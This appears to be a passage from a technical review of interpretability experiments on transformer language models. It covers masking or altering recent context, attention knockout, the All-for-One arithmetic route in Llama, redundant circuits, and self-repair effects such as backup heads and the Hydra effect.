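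It is less clear how much information travels that far. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the effective reach stays close to a single window however deep the model is, because each step dilutes the information and the residual stream gives more weight to what is already at a position. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It kept only half of a video transformer's heads, either those with the shortest attention distances or those with the longest, and slightly changed one central token. In deep layers, distant tokens responded more strongly when the short-range heads were kept. However, these heads had no strict window, so some may have read distant tokens directly.

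Kim restricted attention in every layer of the 92-million-parameter transformer to the nearest 64 positions, without retraining it, and the loss rose by 0.36 nats per token. Some information from further back may still have reached the prediction through intermediate positions, since twelve layers of such windows could in principle reach about 750 tokens back. The increase therefore doesn't measure the value of all context beyond 64 tokens.

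Kim also tested models with separate layers for storing context and for making predictions. Limiting only the prediction layers to the nearest 64 positions increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 nats. The storage layers at those positions could still access distant text and relay information from it, but in the trained models this relay evidently didn't fully replace direct access.

### Masking, deleting, replacing and shuffling

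Instead of masking attention, an experimenter can alter the text itself.

| Method | What happens to the recent words | Positions | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Unreadable | A gap of $w$ remains | Attention weight moves to other tokens |
| Deletion | Gone | The gap usually closes | Distant words appear adjacent to the current one |
| Replacement | Other words take their place | Unchanged | The model receives false information |
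| Shuffling | Still there, in the wrong order | Unchanged | The text becomes ungrammatical |

In an ordinary transformer, masking the $w$ most recent tokens from the scored position in every layer gives exactly the same prediction as deleting them and leaving their position numbers unused. In both cases, the model computes the earlier positions without the hidden tokens, and the scored position reads only those positions and itself. The two methods differ only if the experimenter renumbers the remaining tokens, as normally happens when a shortened text goes back into the model. For example, deleting "and then" from "Mary saw Tom and then Mary" leaves "Mary saw Tom Mary". After renumbering, a head at the last "Mary" that attends to the preceding token now attends to "Tom".

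Position numbers hardly seem to matter for looking up distant facts. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long document and changed the positions that Mistral-7B had stored for distant tokens. He tried 25 such edits, including one that gave every distant token the same position, and the model found the code in all 7,500 trials. This is little evidence about predictions that depend on which words are adjacent.

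Replacement keeps the length and numbering of the text but can cause spoofing, for instance if the experimenter replaces words about football with words about cooking. Shuffling doesn't hide the recent words, so it tests only whether their order matters.

A natural control for any of these methods is to apply it to the same number of distant tokens. The control must leave the first few tokens of the text alone, because heads often use them as sinks. In Oskin's measurements, sink tokens received 60 percent of all attention weight. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes how performance collapses when the first tokens fall outside the window, and how keeping the first four visible prevents this. If the control removed the sinks, hiding distant text might look more harmful than hiding recent text for that reason alone.

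A control that hides the same number of distant tokens doesn't displace the same amount of attention weight. The 64 tokens before the current one held about 45 percent of Mistral-7B's non-sink attention, or 18 percent of the total. In Oskin's 2,048-token samples, an average stretch of 64 distant tokens would hold only a few percent of the non-sink attention. A second control could therefore hide enough distant tokens to displace as much weight as hiding the recent ones does.

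### Altered context in an older network

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and summarises the text so far in a running state. They trained it normally on news articles or Wikipedia. Because the model had no attention to mask, they altered the text instead, and only at test time.

The network first received only the last $n$ tokens. Perplexity came within 1 percent of its full-context value at about 150 tokens for the news articles and 250 for Wikipedia. Only the last 10 tokens mattered when predicting determiners such as "the", while infrequent words benefited from more than 200.

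They then shuffled stretches of 20 tokens at different distances. This did substantial harm only within the last 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing it with random text from the training data did have an effect. The network's predictions evidently depended on which words had appeared there, but not much on their order.

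In their deletion experiment, removing all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 percent, while removing the same number of random tokens, as a control, raised it by 17 percent. Removing the function words raised it by about 15 percent, close to the effect of random deletion. Without the control, that 15 percent might have been mistaken for evidence that function words were especially important.

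When the next word had already appeared in the last 50 tokens, replacing its earlier occurrences with other words did more harm than deleting them. Both methods remove the word the network could have copied, so the extra harm probably comes from the substitutes.

Khandelwal and colleagues knew that the network had never trained on such text, and they described their losses as upper bounds.

### Training on the altered context

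To separate lost information from unfamiliar input, O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained a new model for each alteration. They used the GPT-2 architecture and Wikipedia text. Each model received 512 altered tokens followed by normal text, and learned to predict the normal text. Two more models trained with the 512 tokens intact and with none of them. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

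$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where each $L$ is the loss of the model that trained under that condition. If the losses were 3.00 nats without the extra text, 2.96 with it and 2.97 with an altered version, the alteration would have removed a quarter of the usable information.

| Change to the 512 tokens | Share removed, first 256 tokens afterwards | Share removed, next 256 tokens |
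|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before them | 55% | 69% |

So word order far from the prediction carries usable information, even though Khandelwal's LSTM did not use it. Some alterations that do a lot of harm at test time removed almost no usable information when a model was trained on them. Keeping only the nouns, for instance, preserved most of the information. However, the percentages are shares of a small total, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 percent, or 0.04 nats of loss.

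Their method measures what a model could learn to extract from the altered text. A model trained on intact text may use different information, so a small $\mathcal{A}$ doesn't mean that an ordinary model ignores the removed feature. They also kept the most recent text intact, so measuring the usable information in distant text alone would require training a model with the recent-context mask in place.

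### Few tests on large language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to mask only the nearest tokens in a large language model. Most related work removes distant text instead. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) takes tokens that a model predicts correctly and finds the shortest stretch of recent text from which the model still predicts them, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up. In long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80 percent of the sampled predictions. This shows that recent text is often sufficient but not that it is necessary, because the distant text alone might also have been sufficient.

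The closest match is *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), which applied two masks to vision transformers, models that divide an image into patches. One mask let patches attend only to neighbours within one or two patches, and the other let them attend only to patches outside that radius. Hiding the distant patches disrupted recognition of overall shape, most of all in the intermediate blocks, while hiding the neighbours had very little effect.

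The result doesn't carry over to text, where neighbouring tokens matter much more for predicting the next one. The mask also leaks because patches can exchange information in both directions, so a hidden neighbour's content can still reach a patch through a distant one. The token that summarises the image for classification could attend to everything throughout.

Oskin's experiments raise a different problem with hiding a language model's recent context, which is that recent tokens may already contain the distant information. Mistral-7B read a 32,000-token document containing a word paired with a seven-digit code. A question at the end named the word and asked for the code. Oskin hid the passage with the code from every position before a chosen point in the question. The model gave the right code in 16 of 16 trials when the passage was visible from the named word onwards, but in 8 of 16 when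 it was visible only from the position predicting the first digit onwards. With three similar codes in the document, the results were 8 of 8 and 2 of 8.

So the position of the named word seems to do part of the lookup, and the position that predicts the answer depends on it. Hiding the recent tokens from the predicting position would cut it off from both the question and whatever those tokens had gathered from the document. A fall in accuracy therefore wouldn't show that the answer had come from recent text.

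### Masking parts of a model's written reasoning

Researchers have recently used attention masks to hide a sentence in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer from everything that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and half were correct. The researchers blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and used the KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

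No later token can attend to the hidden sentence in any layer, so none can get information directly from its vectors. The sentence's content can still appear elsewhere in the text, because Bogdan and colleagues kept the rest of the solution as the model had written it. One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. If the model wrote that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, and then wrote "20 bits" in the next sentence, later tokens can still read that result when the first sentence is hidden. The method therefore estimates a sentence's direct effect on later ones.

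It also assumes that the mask doesn't disrupt the model in other ways. To check this, Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with resampling, which needs no mask. They had the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared how often a given later sentence appeared when the original sentence was kept and when the model wrote something different in its place. The masking and resampling results correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

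Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and captures indirect effects as well. The correlations do show that masking detects some real effects. But a correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the ranking unexplained, so the check gives little assurance about any particular pair of sentences.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete a sentence instead and measure how the probability of each later sentence changes. On GSM8K, their scores predicted the models' behaviour up to 15 to 30 percent better than those from Bogdan and colleagues' masking. Both methods remove the same information, because masking a sentence from all later tokens in every layer is equivalent to deleting it and leaving a gap in the position numbering. The advantage must therefore come from closing the gap or from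 the different way of scoring the effect. Wei and colleagues score only the sentence the model wrote, while the KL divergence used with masking also counts changes in the probabilities of words it didn't write.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used masking to study how Olmo-3-7B adds numbers in writing. Dalton compared the model after three successive stages of training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The effect of hiding a step fell steeply with distance. Hiding a step changed predictions for the next step by 0.75 to 1.42 nats per token, depending on the training stage, but changed predictions for steps 11 or more away by only 0.01 to 0.02.

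These figures measure how much the model's predictions changed, and not every change is harmful. Hiding a step near the end changed the predictions for the answer considerably, but on average it slightly raised the probability of the model's original answer.

Dalton then let the models write their own continuations with one step hidden. Hiding a step that used a carried digit, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", disrupted the relevant digit of the answer only slightly more than hiding a random step did. The carry usually also appeared in the preceding step, so it was still available to the model. Dalton therefore hid both steps and compared the effect with that of hiding a random pair.

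| Accuracy after | Nothing hidden | Both carry steps hidden | Random pair hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 92.9% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Preference training | 78.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 53.6% | 78.6% |

Hiding both steps did more harm than the control in all three versions, so hiding one step at a time would not have shown how much the models depended on the written carry. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 28 problems, and the difference from the control on the relevant digit alone was clear only in the final version. Hiding both steps also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing its answer, so losing the carry can't account for all the damage.

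## Leaving only one narrow route open

The interventions so far each close one part of a model. The reverse test closes all but one route to check whether that route is enough for the task.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse test on mental arithmetic, where a model answers a sum such as 42 + 20 + 15 in a single token without writing out any steps. They looked for the least exchange of information between tokens that still gives the right answer. A model could add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" in its early layers and bring in the 15 later. It could also leave the numbers at their own positions until late in the network and do all the adding at the last token.

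### Averaging out the other numbers

For the early layers they developed context-aware mean ablation. Ordinary mean ablation would erase the number at a position along with everything else. The context-aware version averages only over prompts that have the same token at that position. Write $x_i^{(L)}(p)$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after the first $L$ layers on prompt $p$, and $p_i$ for the token there. The replacement is

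$$\tilde{x}_i^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{p'}\big[\,x_i^{(L)}(p') \;\big|\; p'_i = p_i\,\big]$$

where $p'$ is a random prompt for the same task, with the same operators and spaces but other numbers.

In "42 + 20 + 15 = ", the vector at "20" becomes an average over sums with 20 in second place and any number in first place. It still encodes 20, but nothing about 42. The last token is the space after the equals sign, so its vector becomes an average over sums of any three numbers and encodes none of the numbers in this prompt. The averages come from ordinary runs, so they keep the results of whatever general computation the early layers do, such as encoding that the prompt is a sum of three numbers.

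For the later layers, they used attention-based peeking, a form of attention knockout that lets each token $i$ attend only to a set of positions $K_i$. Every $K_i$ includes the start-of-text token, because removing attention to it ruined performance.

### The three stages

The two methods together give what they call the All-for-One subgraph. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, it looks like this:

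| Layers | What the last token can read | What the other tokens can read |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | No other number (averaged vectors) | No other number (averaged vectors) |
| 15–16 | Every token | Themselves and the start token |
| 17–31 | Itself and the start token | Themselves and the start token |

They found these boundaries one at a time. First they lengthened the waiting period, in which the averages replace the real vectors, until performance failed. Then they stopped all tokens except the last from reading one another in the remaining layers, which did not hurt performance. Finally they shortened the stretch in which the last token could read the others, and found that two layers were enough.

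They measure faithfulness, the share of problems solved by the intact model that the restricted model also solves. It was 0.995 on A + B + C, but fell sharply when the waiting period was extended by one layer, so that the last token could no longer read the numbers in layer 15.

The prompt has ten tokens. Excluding the start token, the intact model has 36 links between different tokens in each layer, or 1,152 in all. In the restricted model, only 16 of these can carry information about the particular sum. The vector at "20" receives no information about 42, so the model can't add the two numbers there and has to do all the adding at the last token.

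### Other sums, other models

Faithfulness varied a good deal between operations. The table gives the intact model's accuracy, then the faithfulness of the same three-stage restriction.

| Operation | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
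| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The one very low score is for an operation that Llama-3-8B usually gets wrong anyway, and Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that the model has no consistent method for it. More surprisingly, adding two numbers scores lower than adding three. The wording seems to matter here, since faithfulness in Llama-3-8B rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is" instead of bare symbols.

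Changing the wording could also make the restricted model fail almost completely. On a word problem about John's and Jane's cookies, the intact Llama-3-8B was right 99.8 percent of the time, but the restricted model's faithfulness was 0.005. On a line of Python that prints a + b, faithfulness was 0.001. The arithmetic is the same, so in these prompts the model must depend on some exchange between tokens that the restriction removes. Perhaps information about the numbers moves to words such as "Together" before it reaches the last token, but nobody has tested that.

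Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed a shorter waiting period (nine layers) and a longer transfer (seven or eight layers). With these settings, faithfulness on two-number problems ranged from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model showed a sharp boundary like Llama's at layer 15, and both solve few of these problems to begin with.

### Four replacements that failed

Before settling on context-aware averages, one might try simpler ways to keep the early tokens apart. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four:

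- copying each token's embedding straight into layer 15
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens
- letting each token attend only to itself and the start token in the first 15 layers
- running each token alone, after a start token, and using the vector that results

Faithfulness was zero for all four. The researchers think the first two produce vectors unlike any that layer 15 normally receives, and that the last two leave out the general context of an arithmetic problem.

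An experimenter who had stopped after these four would have concluded that the early layers must pass numbers between tokens. So a route may fail the reverse test because of what the experimenter put in place of everything else. The failures also limit what "waiting" means. The early layers do need to pass something between tokens, but it doesn't have to be the numbers in this particular sum.

### One route of several

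Success is ambiguous too, because another route might have passed the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1.

| | Output when $X = 0$ | Output when $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact system | 0 | 1 |
| Only $A$ kept, $B$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
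| Only $B$ kept, $A$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ set to 1, $B$ left alone | 1 | 1 |

As with two interchangeable heads, each component is sufficient but not necessary. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, because the two explanations are the same size. Giving $A$ the value it would have on the other input does reveal its role, as in the last row, where the output for $X = 0$ becomes wrong. But this works in only one direction, because setting $A$ to 0 when $X = 1$ has no effect.

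Real models also have several sufficient routes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of very small networks trained on logical functions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same in GPT-2, on sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. They trained a mask to keep as few connections between components as possible and zero the rest, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two subgraphs kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 percent of the total. Both chose the right name every time, though they shared only 96 connections.

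They conclude that such redundancy is a feature of the model's normal operation. The experiment doesn't establish this, since an optimiser that searches tens of thousands of connections for a working combination may assemble one that the intact model never uses. Li and Janson's optimal ablation raises the same doubt. The removal test doesn't settle it. With the first subgraph's connections zeroed and all others open, accuracy fell to 46 percent, even though all but 96 of the second subgraph's connections remained.

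To show that the model uses a route, and not only that the route is sufficient, an experimenter has to go back to the intact model and either remove the route or replace its activations with those from another input.

Zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other prompts can give different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had no effect, because the values hardly vary between questions. The model needs these neurons' signal, but there is no sign that it carries information about a particular capital.

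Swapping neuron values also needs a control. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' values from the question about the first step made Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and similar swaps worked in 10 of 11 such questions. Values from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85 percent of the right answer's lead, which means much of the effect was disruption. Smaller groups of neurons were often enough to flip the answer. Two groups with no neurons in common could each flip it in 3 of the 10 questions that flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model.

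### Does Llama use the All-for-One route?

Mamidanna and colleagues ran removal tests on the intact Llama-3-8B. In one layer at a time, they blocked the last token from attending to any token except itself and the start token, leaving all other attention links open. Performance dropped sharply on every task when they did this in layer 15, and on all but two tasks when they did it in layer 16. So the intact model depends on the links that the restricted model keeps.

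They also removed the attention heads in those two layers one by one, starting with the least useful. Accuracy on A + B + C was still 98.8 percent after they removed 59 of the 64 heads, and fell to 0.8 percent after they removed the last five. When they repeated the procedure in the restricted model, the same five heads were the last five remaining. Three of these heads attend from the last token to the first, second and third numbers, respectively.

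Cutting the last token's links in layer 13 harmed the intact model's performance on A − B − C and A − B + C. This doesn't fit with the restricted model's faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C, because that model's last token receives no information about the numbers until layer 15. Either the intact model uses an earlier transfer of information that it doesn't need, or the cut itself did the damage by shifting attention weight onto the start token.

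The removal tests don't show what information the links carry. A head that attends to the second number could be fetching that number, or a partial sum the model already computed at that position. Mamidanna and colleagues didn't swap the links' contents to find out, but two later studies did so for sums of two numbers.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, ran Llama-3-8B on pairs of three-digit sums and copied the last token's vector from one run into the other. The answer never switched to the other sum when the vector was copied at layer 16 or earlier, and always switched from layer 17 on. Copying the vectors of all the other tokens instead switched about 99 percent of answers up to layer 16 and almost none afterwards. Zeroing all attention outputs from layer 18 on left at least 99.9 percent of answers correct, while starting one layer earlier left almost none correct. Yan's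 setup numbers the layers from 1, but the numbering isn't consistent throughout the paper, so the two studies place the end of the transfer either in the same layer or one layer apart.

Yan's swap moves the whole vector, so it can't show whether the last token receives the two numbers or their sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) answer this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They trained a method to find a small part of the last token's vector that encodes just one input, such as the month in "six months after October". When they copied that part into a run on "two months after April", the model answered "December", which is two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and a part that encodes the result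 appeared. Ordinary addition followed the same pattern. The last token therefore receives the inputs separately, and an MLP combines them there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that, in this kind of patching, a trained search for the right part of a vector can succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Still, separately trained searches on four tasks all identified the same layer, which would be an odd coincidence if they had succeeded that way.

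For three numbers the question is still open, because no one has swapped the first number and checked whether the vector at the second changes in a way that affects the answer. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the intermediate result of a longer calculation became the top-ranked token at some layer in 63.6 percent of 4,401 prompts, always after an MLP and never before layer 16. That is late enough to be consistent with a partial sum computed at the last token, but the study only read the result out, which doesn't show that the model used it.

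### Copying a name within a window of layers

If arithmetic needs only two layers of reading, copying a word from the prompt might need even fewer. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Each prompt contains a statement such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name.

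They use three runs to confine reading to a window of layers. The first processes the prompt up to the start of the window and saves the vector at "Einstein". In the second, the last position can read that vector only until the window ends, when they save the last position's own vector. The third run replaces the name with a neutral token. They insert the vector saved from the second run at the last position, and the model finishes its answer from there. No other token can read the name in any run, so information about the name can't bypass the window.

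The model never produced the name with windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in its first half. In the second half, success peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 for the two shorter windows, and recovered towards the end. With the longest window, success was close to complete. These rates somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers first discarded prompts that failed once the other tokens could no longer attend to the name, which eliminated one of their five prompt templates.

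They also ran the removal test on the otherwise intact model, this time setting the attention weight on the name to zero after the softmax, so the weight disappears instead of moving to other tokens. Blocking eight layers in the first half did little, but blocking eight in the second half did much more, especially just past the midpoint and at the very end, with the same gap near layer 24.

They call both late groups sufficient and necessary. Strictly, that can't be right, because if each group were sufficient alone, the model wouldn't need the other. But an eight-layer window recovers only some of the names, and blocking eight layers loses only some of them. Probably both groups contribute, and either one alone is enough for the easier cases.

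The other tokens matter more here than in the arithmetic case, where Llama could do sums without any loss when they stopped reading one another. When the researchers blocked only Qwen's context tokens from reading the name and left the last position free to read it, almost half of the answers identified the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates the model often failed to identify the person at all, answering "Mouse", for example, when asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" is a person's name.

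The context tokens don't seem to hold a copy of the name, because the last position almost always failed when it could read the context but not the name. A description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" raised the number of successes, while a wrong description or "a human" helped little or not at all. Instead, the context seems to affect how strongly the last position attends to the name. In the two templates with the worst failures, that attention had dropped sharply, and resetting it to its original strength restored the right person in almost every case. Letting the context tokens read the name in just two layers also helped a great deal, whether those were layers 5–6, 12–13 or 19–20, which is another sign that several routes can do the same job.

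This study therefore provides the evidence from removal, and restoring attention shows why some answers fail. But the study swaps content only in the restricted setup, where the saved vector is the model's only source for the name. A complete case would also require replacing "Einstein" with "Newton" in what the late layers read, with the rest of the model intact.

### Short paths through the layers in factual recall

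In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) narrowed the route differently. They asked how few layers have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first find where the processing can stop. Writing $x_e^{(\ell)}$ for the vectors at the name after layer $\ell$, they freeze them from that layer on,

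$$x_e^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow x_e^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

and look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".

Then they search for layers to skip. To test a path through layers 4 and 8, they feed Merkel's embedding directly into layer 4 and layer 4's output directly into layer 8. All other layers up to layer 8 get vectors from a run on Bill Gates, so any information from those layers that reaches later tokens favours "English". If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers weren't needed. The search always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer.

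A second search dropped the requirement that the path end by the layer found in the first step, and found a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The table gives averages, with the embedding counted as a step.

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Final layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
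| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen's paths and the alternative paths better than Llama's first paths, two-thirds of which skip nothing. The redundancy is clearer, because for about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They tried only a few of the possible combinations, so they probably missed some paths.

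A path can also involve more than one token position. When the researchers gave the later layers only the finished vector from the end of the first path, and Gates's vectors everywhere before it, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of facts and Qwen on 56.05 percent. In those cases, information from the name must have been reaching other tokens while the model was still processing the name.

These experiments don't show which path the intact model takes. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this for the alternative paths, which they suggest may be remnants of training. They call the first path the natural one, but they also found it by intervention. The vector at layer 5 would be enough if frozen, but the model may not use it in that form. In an ordinary run, the name passes through more than twenty further layers, and Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments on older models suggest that information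 about the subject reaches the last token mostly in the middle-to-upper layers. The alternative paths also depend on the method. In Llama, they ended at layer 13.93 on average when the skipped layers received a frozen copy of Gates's vector, and at layer 17.73 with Merkel's.

The closest they came to a removal test was to run a path to its end and then overwrite the result with Gates's vectors, which destroyed the right answer in more than 94 percent of cases. But they had already closed every other path, so none could have replaced the one they overwrote. They did not try feeding Gates's vectors only to the layers of the first path while the rest of the model processed Merkel's name as usual. If the answer then became "English", that would show the model was using that path. If it stayed "German", the result would be ambiguous, since another path could have taken over.

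## When a second route takes over

The table describes an invented model with two routes to an answer, either of which is enough on its own. The model answers yes-or-no questions, so it would get half of them right by guessing.

| Removed | Accuracy | What B adds, if both routes always run | What B adds, if it only replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | The answer | Nothing |
| A | 100% | The answer | The answer |
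| B | 100% | Removed | Removed |
| A and B | 50% | Removed | Removed |

Removing one part at a time would make both routes look unnecessary, even though the model needs at least one of them to answer. Removing parts in pairs would expose the backup route, but the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small form 12,090 pairs, and even testing them all could miss cases where three or more parts can do the same job.

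The last two columns describe models with the same accuracy, but in one B always contributes to the answer, while in the other it contributes only when A is missing. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure what B adds in the intact model. Several studies since 2022 have found parts that look like backups, but a paper from October 2026 argues that they are something else.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

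Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John at the store. They worked backwards from the output scores, identifying at each step the heads whose output the later heads used. They found 28 attention heads and grouped them into seven classes. Some heads detect that "Mary" appears twice. Others stop the name-mover heads from attending to "Mary", so the name movers attend to "John" and copy it to the output.

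When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, other heads copied "John" instead. These heads don't normally move the name to the output, so the team called them backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues also found negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name. They speculate that these heads help by making the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. Knocking out the name movers also weakened the negative heads, so "John" recovered some of its score both because some heads added more to it and because others subtracted less.

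### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads, since dropout encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. It then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 raise the predicted token's score by more than it had in the intact model. The direct effects of most other attention layers hardly changed.

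Late MLPs responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lowered the score of the token the model was about to predict. When an attention layer that promoted this token was missing, they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The balance shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the later layers' response came from MLPs that lowered the score less. The lost direct effect at that layer explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' response.

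McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model. One part outputs $x$ and a later part adds $f$, so the total is $y = x + f$. Suppose $x$ is normally 2.

| What the later part does | Total in the intact model | Total with $x$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels $x$ | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Replaces $x$ if it is missing | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Ablating $x$ has no effect on the total in either row. This result is accurate if the later part cancels $x$, since $x$ made no difference to the total in the intact model either, but misleading if the later part replaces $x$, since $x$ had been supplying the whole total. Interpreting a small ablation effect therefore requires knowing what the later parts were doing before the ablation.

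It's unclear why a model would learn to replace missing parts, since no parts go missing when people use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favour models that can do without it, but they didn't test this.

### Normalisation and a few neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary text when they remove only one attention head. They resample-ablated heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using a million tokens of text for most of the models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later parts of the model restored very little, and sometimes they restored more than the head had contributed, so the prediction improved. For some heads with large direct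 effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP comes after them. Only the final normalisation could have caused it. Its rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This part of self-repair is a by-product of the arithmetic, although Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose.

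Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most usually did so by lowering the correct token's score less than it had before the ablation. The neurons involved changed with the text. On the tokens with the most self-repair for one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16 percent of the time.

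Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They also speculated about why some later parts might add more after an ablation. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer makes an update that tends to reduce the draft's error. Several heads could do the same task, but each does it only if no earlier head has. If an experimenter removes the head that normally does the task, it is still undone when a later head reads the stream, so the later head does it.

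### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a single explanation: the later parts respond to the earlier part in a fixed proportion, whether or not it is damaged. Deleting the earlier part gives only two states to compare, so it can't distinguish a later part that switches on from one that responds a little to every change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied how much signal they removed.

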